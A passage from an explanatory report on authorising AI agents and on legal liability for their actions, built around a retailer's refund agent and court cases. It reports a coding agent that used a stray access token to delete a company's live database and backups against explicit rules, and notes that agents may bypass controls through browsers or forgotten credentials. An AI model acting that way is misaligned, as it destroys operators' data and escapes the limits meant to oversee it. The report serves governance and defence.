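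Alternatively, the refund service can check each token with the authorisation server before paying. Revocation then takes effect immediately, but refunds stop whenever the server is down. At seven refunds a minute the extra requests add almost no load, so this is probably the best choice for payments, while policy lookups can rely on token expiry.

Cancelling an agent's tokens leaves its registration in place, and the agent may be able to get new tokens. South therefore recommends removing an agent's identity from every connected system when the agent is compromised or retired. An operator can do this only if it knows which agents it has. When OpenAI shut down its research models, for example, it at first missed one version.

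### What is in use and what is still a proposal

Token exchange is a published standard, and companies already use some methods for identifying software. One of these, SPIFFE, gives each program a short-lived identity after checking the computer it runs on. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, rates SPIFFE as available but notes that it covers only identity, not permissions. SPIFFE also works poorly between companies because an outsider cannot inspect the computer.

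South considers existing OAuth methods adequate for an agent that works inside one organisation while its user is present, but less suitable for agents that work for days, deal with other companies or serve several people at once. This is an expert judgement, without measurements to support it. Most of the refund agent's work is of the first kind, but its dealings with the payment company are not.

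The most ambitious designs are still proposals. South and colleagues present their three credentials as a framework and report no test of it in the main text of their paper. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader framework for people and AI agents that assign tasks to one another. It covers the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and is meant to inform future protocols.

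NIST has not yet built its planned demonstration. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) listed standards that companies could apply to agents and asked for advice on how to use them. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a talk in November. The notice still described the demonstration as planned.

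Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update includes case studies of organisations that have applied the advice. Case studies can show that the advice is workable, but measuring how much harm it prevents would require a comparison with similar organisations that did not follow it.

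### An arrangement for the retailer

The retailer can apply much of this guidance without waiting for new standards. It should start with an inventory with an entry like this for each agent.

| Item | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Refund manager; a named deputy at other times |
| Tools | Look up order, check policy, issue refund, notify customer |
| Limits per run | One customer, €200, ten minutes |
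| Limits overall | €200 per customer in 30 days; a maximum per hour for all customers |
| Needs approval | Larger refunds; refunds to a different card |
| May pass on | Refunds of delivery charges, up to €20 |
| How to stop it | Refund service refuses all tokens that name the agent |
| Last test of the stop | Date, and seconds until the last payment |

The inventory has to match the agents that are running. LatticeFlow AI's summary of Singapore's controls recommends issuing and tracking all identities and permissions from one central system, and removing those no longer needed. If the authorisation server refuses any agent missing from the inventory, staff have a strong reason to keep the inventory up to date. This check will not reveal agents that use an employee's password.

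Sources disagree about who should own an agent. Singapore's framework allows an agent's identity to be linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech wants a human owner to approve what each agent can do and which risks it may take. A named person seems better for the retailer, because somebody has to respond when an account holder reports a theft. That person also needs the power to stop the agent, and the retailer has to name a successor when the owner leaves.

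A spending limit across all customers protects a retailer against a runaway agent but not against ordinary fraud. Suppose the agent normally issues 10,000 refunds a day, averaging €50 each, for a total of €500,000. A daily limit 20 per cent higher leaves room for €100,000 in losses, so a €900 theft on a normal day would not trigger it. An hourly limit with the same margin would cap the extra loss at about €4,200 an hour, though the retailer would have to adjust it for busy periods.

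The retailer should still require an employee's approval for payments it probably cannot recover, such as refunds to a different card. Singapore's IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine how risky an agent is. An OpenID standard called CIBA can send the approval request to an employee's phone and let the agent continue with other work while it waits. *AI Identity* objects that human approval cannot keep up with autonomous agents. That would be true if employees had to approve 10,000 refunds a day, but they can keep up with the 105 that go to a different card.

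Staff should test stopping the agent on the live system, using made-up customers. They should start several refunds, including some that involve the helper, then cut off the agent and record when the last payment goes through. The test should include a night or a weekend, when the deputy has to respond. Because the agent has its own identity, the refund service can reject its calls even if the agent's platform can only stop all the retailer's agents at once. Customers also need another way to get help while the agent is off, or staff will hesitate to stop it.

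### When every permission is valid

The headphone refund would pass every check in the token example. The thief had signed in to account 20931, the order belonged to that account, and €180 was below the limit. The token proves that the agent was allowed to pay, but not that the account's owner wanted the money to go to card 9032. To stop the payment, the retailer would have to add "purchase card only" to the token.

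South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's resources, such as data and tools, and limiting its tasks. Ordinary software can reliably restrict an agent to one customer's orders, but it cannot easily enforce "refund only faulty goods", because it would have to determine whether an item is faulty. The researchers therefore recommend strict limits on resources, with plain-language task instructions as additional guidance. They say a language model could translate a manager's wishes into formal limits for the manager to approve, but acknowledge that the manager might overlook a mistake.

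Tight limits also prevent useful work. Security specialists recommend "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. South argues that this conflicts with authorising a flexible agent in advance, and Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. Neither paper measures how much useful work is lost. The nearest evidence is the test of AgentSpec on retail tasks, where the number of tasks completed without a violation fell for every model once the blocking rules applied.

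Even a sensible time limit can interrupt legitimate work. If an agent's access token lasts ten minutes and a customer takes 12 to find a photograph of a broken lamp, the token will have expired. The program could renew it automatically, but then the limit would restrict very little. A reasonable compromise is to allow one renewal and then pass the case to a person. NIST also warns that a tightly restricted agent may exploit security flaws or use forgotten credentials to gain more access, so the agent needs an approved way to request it.

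Actions that are each permitted can be harmful in combination. South gives the example of a finance chief who lets an agent answer questions in a group chat. The agent is allowed to read salaries on the chief's behalf and to post in the chat, so it can reveal salaries to everyone there. One remedy is to give the agent only the permissions that all members of the group share, but then it cannot answer the chief's own questions about pay. The same problem can arise with two agents if one is allowed to read a retailer's customer list and the other is allowed to email outsiders. Each service checks only the call it receives, so the retailer would need a rule that covers the whole sequence of calls.

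All these limits fail if the agent can avoid the checks. South warns that agents that operate websites by clicking buttons bypass the controls on direct calls between programs. If the refund agent can open the refund system in an employee's browser, the system will treat its clicks as the employee's, and the token's €200 limit will not apply. NIST adds that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Before relying on the new tokens, the retailer should search the agent's computer for old passwords and keys and cancel any it finds.

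## Legal responsibility for what an agent does

An agent can stay within every limit on its authority and still leave a customer out of pocket. Suppose the headphones from order 58377 stop working a week after the thief's refund. The real owner of the account asks for €180, but the retailer's records show the order as already refunded, so the retailer refuses. The customer could blame the retailer, the company that supplied the agent, the developer of the model, or the maker of a refund tool that accepts any card. (The thief owes the money too, but the customer has little chance of finding the thief.)

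Four kinds of legal claim might help. The details vary by country, but in outline they work like this.

| Claim | Who might have to pay | What the customer must prove | What a log could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Retailer | It owed a refund and did not pay | The money went to card 9032 |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the customer a duty of care | Carelessness that caused the loss | Earlier thefts or alarms that staff ignored |
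| Responsibility for someone else's acts | Retailer | The wrongdoer was acting for the retailer | The agent's task and whose authority it used |
| Product liability | Manufacturer of the agent or of a component | A defect, a type of damage the law covers, and a link between them | How the product behaved |

The contract claim is the simplest because the customer does not have to explain how the agent works or show that anyone was careless. The retailer promised refunds for faulty goods, and paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt to a customer. The retailer might reply that the customer let the password leak, but its log records only that somebody signed in with the right password.

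A contract can also put the loss on the user. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase announced that it was blocking outside AI agents from its customers' accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). The bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

The third claim works well against employers, who usually have to pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those staff carefully. If the same rule covered agents, customers would not have to find a fault in the retailer's monitoring. But the rule applies only when the wrongdoer has legal duties, and software has none. In the two best-known cases so far, the judges did not need to treat software as an employee.

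### A chatbot's promise

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but was not given the reduced fare. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

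British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). To win, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and said it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity". He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

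Much of the case depended on what evidence each side produced. Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Air Canada relied on contract terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline. He therefore accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight before taxes and charges. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

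A retailer that deletes its agent's conversations could be in the same position if the customer has a screenshot. But if neither side has a record, the customer may well lose, because the customer has to prove the claim.

Lawyers should be cautious about relying on the decision. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". Rivers found the airline careless without hearing any evidence about how it had tested the chatbot, and a company that could prove thorough testing might do better. The chatbot also only gave information, so the case did not involve an agent taking an action such as paying money to the wrong person.

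### A supplier that decides for its customers

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing Workday, a software supplier, instead of the employers who used its product. They allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them on grounds such as race, age or disability. US discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, and the applicants argue that Workday itself, not its software, is such an agent.

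Judge Rita Lin accepted in 2024 that Workday could count as an agent. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes her statement that employers cannot escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to a third party. The law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that her ruling relied heavily on how much Workday's tools did automatically, since the applicants had plausibly claimed that the tools rejected and advanced candidates. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) reports that the court gave preliminary approval for a collective action in May 2025.

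Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report the latest ruling, dated 22 June 2026. Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law should depend on whether its customers were liable. She held that, if the allegations are true, Workday is directly liable for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf. She dismissed one applicant's new race claim and struck out a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools on its own job applicants, because she had not given permission to add either.

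These rulings decide only which claims can go ahead. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The statutes also concern employment, so a court would not automatically apply them to refunds. But Lin's reasoning is unfavorable to a supplier whose product makes the decision. Unlike a tool that only looks up orders, a platform that decides who gets a refund takes over one of the retailer's functions.

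### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section comes from the bill AB 316 and has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, mentions no defendant who had won with this defense, and cites Air Canada as an example of one that had tried it. So the section probably changes few results. It also creates no new right to compensation, and a customer who sues for negligence still has to prove carelessness.

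TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. But the final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a California retailer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the thief's trick, or that the maker of the refund tool was mostly to blame.

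A defendant may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. These arguments will be hard to tell apart because the same trace might support both. Older traces would help a court distinguish them. If the retailer's log shows five such refunds a day for the past month, the retailer can hardly call the next one unforeseeable.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes a similar view. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed someone's instructions.

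That is not always true. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups. This took about nine seconds and broke the company's explicit rules, but the token allowed the deletion and the platform did not ask for confirmation. The case weakens Ferguson's factual claim more than his conclusion, because the agent disobeyed its instructions using access that people had left available to it.

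His remarks have no legal force, because no rule, statute or court decision backs them. He told lawmakers in April that the FTC should not become a general AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In 2024, the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service, because customers could use it to write fake reviews. He objected, arguing that a provider should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

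Congress has not filled the gap. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent verification of AI developers, was still a proposal in mid-September 2026, when Singh (2026) noted in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that OpenAI supported the verification requirement. Verification could give claimants useful evidence, but it would not determine who must pay damages.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

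The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. Its preamble (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) counts AI providers as manufacturers and keeps manufacturers liable for harm from a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour.

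The owner of the headphones would get nothing under these rules. They cover death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. They exclude purely financial losses and discrimination, so they would not have helped Moffatt or Mobley. The rules could apply if the retailer's agent asked a customer for a picture of a broken kettle and then deleted all the photos on the customer's phone, though a customer with a free backup might have no loss to claim for.

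Several companies could be liable for the lost photos. The company that developed the agent is a manufacturer, and so is one that sells it under its own brand. The retailer becomes a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use or substantially modified someone else's. The developer of the model may be liable for a defective component. The customer can claim the full amount from any company that is liable, and a contract cannot remove that right. An intruder's part in the damage does not reduce the claim, but the customer's own carelessness may reduce it.

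A claim about the photos would go roughly like this:

1. The customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a list of the missing files and the time of the conversation.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as the trace. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It may require the company to present the material in a form that is easy to understand.
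3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
4. If the case is still too complex to prove, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The customer does not have to explain the inner workings of the AI.
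5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Missing logs count against a company only in some cases. According to the preamble, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks a legally required ability to log its operation. But the AI Act's logging duties have not started yet, and they will probably never cover the refund agent. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has, so if the company had no duty to record the trace and did not, the customer has to rely on the fourth step.

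A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. It usually cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software under its control or a missing safety update.

An agent already running before 9 December stays under the old rules at first. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date may bring it under the new ones. Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Switching the agent to a new model might meet this test.

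The start will also be uneven, because an EU directive normally binds companies only through national law. Less than four months before the start, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing their national laws. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

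The European Commission proposed a second directive, on liability for AI, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to sue for negligence. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough. For now, a European customer who loses only money has to rely on contract or national negligence law.

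### Whether anyone deserves the blame

A court can decide who must pay damages without deciding who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Nobody can fully predict and control a machine that learns, so it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer or the operator, and pointless to blame the machine.

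Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe the current form of the problem. No one person controls every cause of an agent's action, the agent acts faster than people can step in, and the law is based on human decisions made one after another. But Medsker and Virmani don't accept "the system was autonomous" as an explanation, because people chose the system's goals, its permissions and where to use it.

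This answer works well for the headphone refund. The retailer could not predict that conversation, but it knew that some customers lie, and it gave the agent a tool that could pay any card on the account. The answer is weaker when every choice was reasonable at the time and the harm was a real surprise. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame in those cases, but somebody still has to bear the loss. The law can assign it to the company that profits from the agent without a finding that the company was careless.

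Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite mistake in 2019, in which blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human, who had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An employee who approves 480 refunds a day fits the description. One can object that some reviewers are careless, and that nobody will check properly if reviewers are never held responsible. In a civil claim the employer usually pays anyway, but the employee can still lose a job over a fraud that a quick look at the screen would not have revealed.

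In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. This law has long addressed problems that AI agents also raise, such as an agent who knows more than the person it acts for or has a lot of discretion. In *AI Agents are not ready*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe that users naturally expect an AI agent to act in their interest, keep their information confidential and report honestly, as they would expect of a lawyer.

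These duties are a useful standard for judging an agent's behaviour, but they do not provide anyone to sue. Software has no money or licence to lose, as a disloyal lawyer does. Kolt himself doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on systems that act so fast and are hard to interpret. It is also unclear who the refund agent should be loyal to, since it works for the retailer but the customer may trust it as an adviser.

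### Who set the conditions

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) want responsibility to stay with the companies that build and deploy agents. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. They argue that someone who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to pursue that goal, which they call "delegated discretion". Users can supervise that discretion only if they understand the system, can see what it does and can control it, and these conditions depend on the builder and the operator.

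Passi and Singh therefore recommend that operators demand certain rights before adopting an agent, including access to incident logs and an independent assessment. The operator should also give a reviewer the time, training and authority to stop the agent. Their fieldwork is good evidence that supervision is hard, but it cannot show how a court should divide a loss.

Singh later applied the idea to the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers, security staff and infrastructure staff each saw part of what the agents were doing. He wants a safety team with the power to refuse a restart. OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, so it had no other company to blame. The retailer's case is harder because it bought most of its system from others.

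The retailer can object that holding it responsible seems unfair, because it can neither inspect nor change the model. It does not know why the model accepted the thief's claims, it could not have retrained the model, and the developer may change the model without asking. A small shop also has little chance of getting audit rights from a large AI company.

But the law makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes, even though employers cannot inspect their employees' minds either. They can choose what an employee may sign, check the results and stop using someone who makes bad mistakes. The retailer had the same options, and restricting refunds to the original card required no knowledge of the model. The comparison fails in one respect, because a faulty model update can affect all 10,000 runs in a day, while ten employees rarely make the same mistake on the same morning. The developer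 should bear a large share of a loss like that, since only the developer could have tested the update before release.

### What each rule rewards

Liability also affects how carefully companies monitor their agents. Suppose a retailer's agent makes mistakes that cost customers €1,000 a day, and a €300-a-day monitor would prevent €600 of this harm. Under a fault-based rule, if a court considers the monitor a reasonable precaution, a retailer without one must pay for the €600 of harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the retailer pays for all harm, however careful it was. If every customer claims and wins, using the monitor lowers the retailer's total daily costs, including the monitor itself, from €600 to €300 under the fault-based rule and from €1,000 to €700 under strict liability.

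| Rule | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | €0 | €300 |
| Fault-based | €600 | €300 |
| Strict | €1,000 | €700 |

Both kinds of liability make the monitor worth buying. Under strict liability the retailer still pays for the remaining €400 of harm, so it has a reason to look for a better monitor or to keep the agent away from risky refunds. Under a fault-based rule customers bear that harm, and the retailer gains nothing from doing more than courts expect. Courts may also expect the wrong precautions, such as having an employee approve every refund even if this stops almost no fraud.

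Neither rule gives the retailer a financial reason to buy the monitor if customers rarely claim, and people rarely take losses of €50 or €180 to court. If only a quarter of the harm leads to a successful claim, going without the monitor costs the retailer €150 under the fault-based rule and €250 under strict liability, both less than the price of the monitor.

It also matters which company is liable. Product liability falls on manufacturers, which can fix a bad model or a badly designed tool. But if the developer paid for everything, the retailer would have less reason to monitor its own agent, which a model provider cannot do for it. The EU rules reduce this problem by letting a company that has compensated a victim recover money from other liable parties under national law. Insurance could still weaken the incentive to monitor agents, unless insurers charge careless operators more. Reed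 Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury.

Logs create a conflict of interest between the retailer and its customers. Suppose keeping full traces helps the retailer find mistakes sooner and cuts the harm from €1,000 to €900 a day. The traces also help customers prove their claims, so the retailer compensates them for half of the harm instead of a quarter. Its payments rise from €250 to €450 a day. Customers are better off, but a retailer that wants only to minimize these payments would delete the traces.

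The conflict is worst under fault-based rules, where an alarm that staff saw and ignored may be the best evidence against the company. Strict liability removes this problem because the customer does not have to prove carelessness. But a claimant under the EU rules still has to prove a defect, which a trace can reveal.

The remedy is to make it more expensive for a company to lack records than to keep them. If a court presumed against a retailer that had no traces, and the retailer had to pay the whole €1,000, keeping traces would save it €550 a day. Rivers did something similar when he held Air Canada's missing evidence against it. The EU presumption works the same way for companies that withhold evidence or break a logging duty, but it is unclear whether it covers a company that lawfully recorded nothing.

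The retailer can also use traces to defend itself. They can show that the agent never made a promise a customer claims it made, or that a supplier's tool misreported an order, which the retailer would need to prove to recover its money. The retailer should specify in its contracts, in advance, which records each supplier must keep and hand over.
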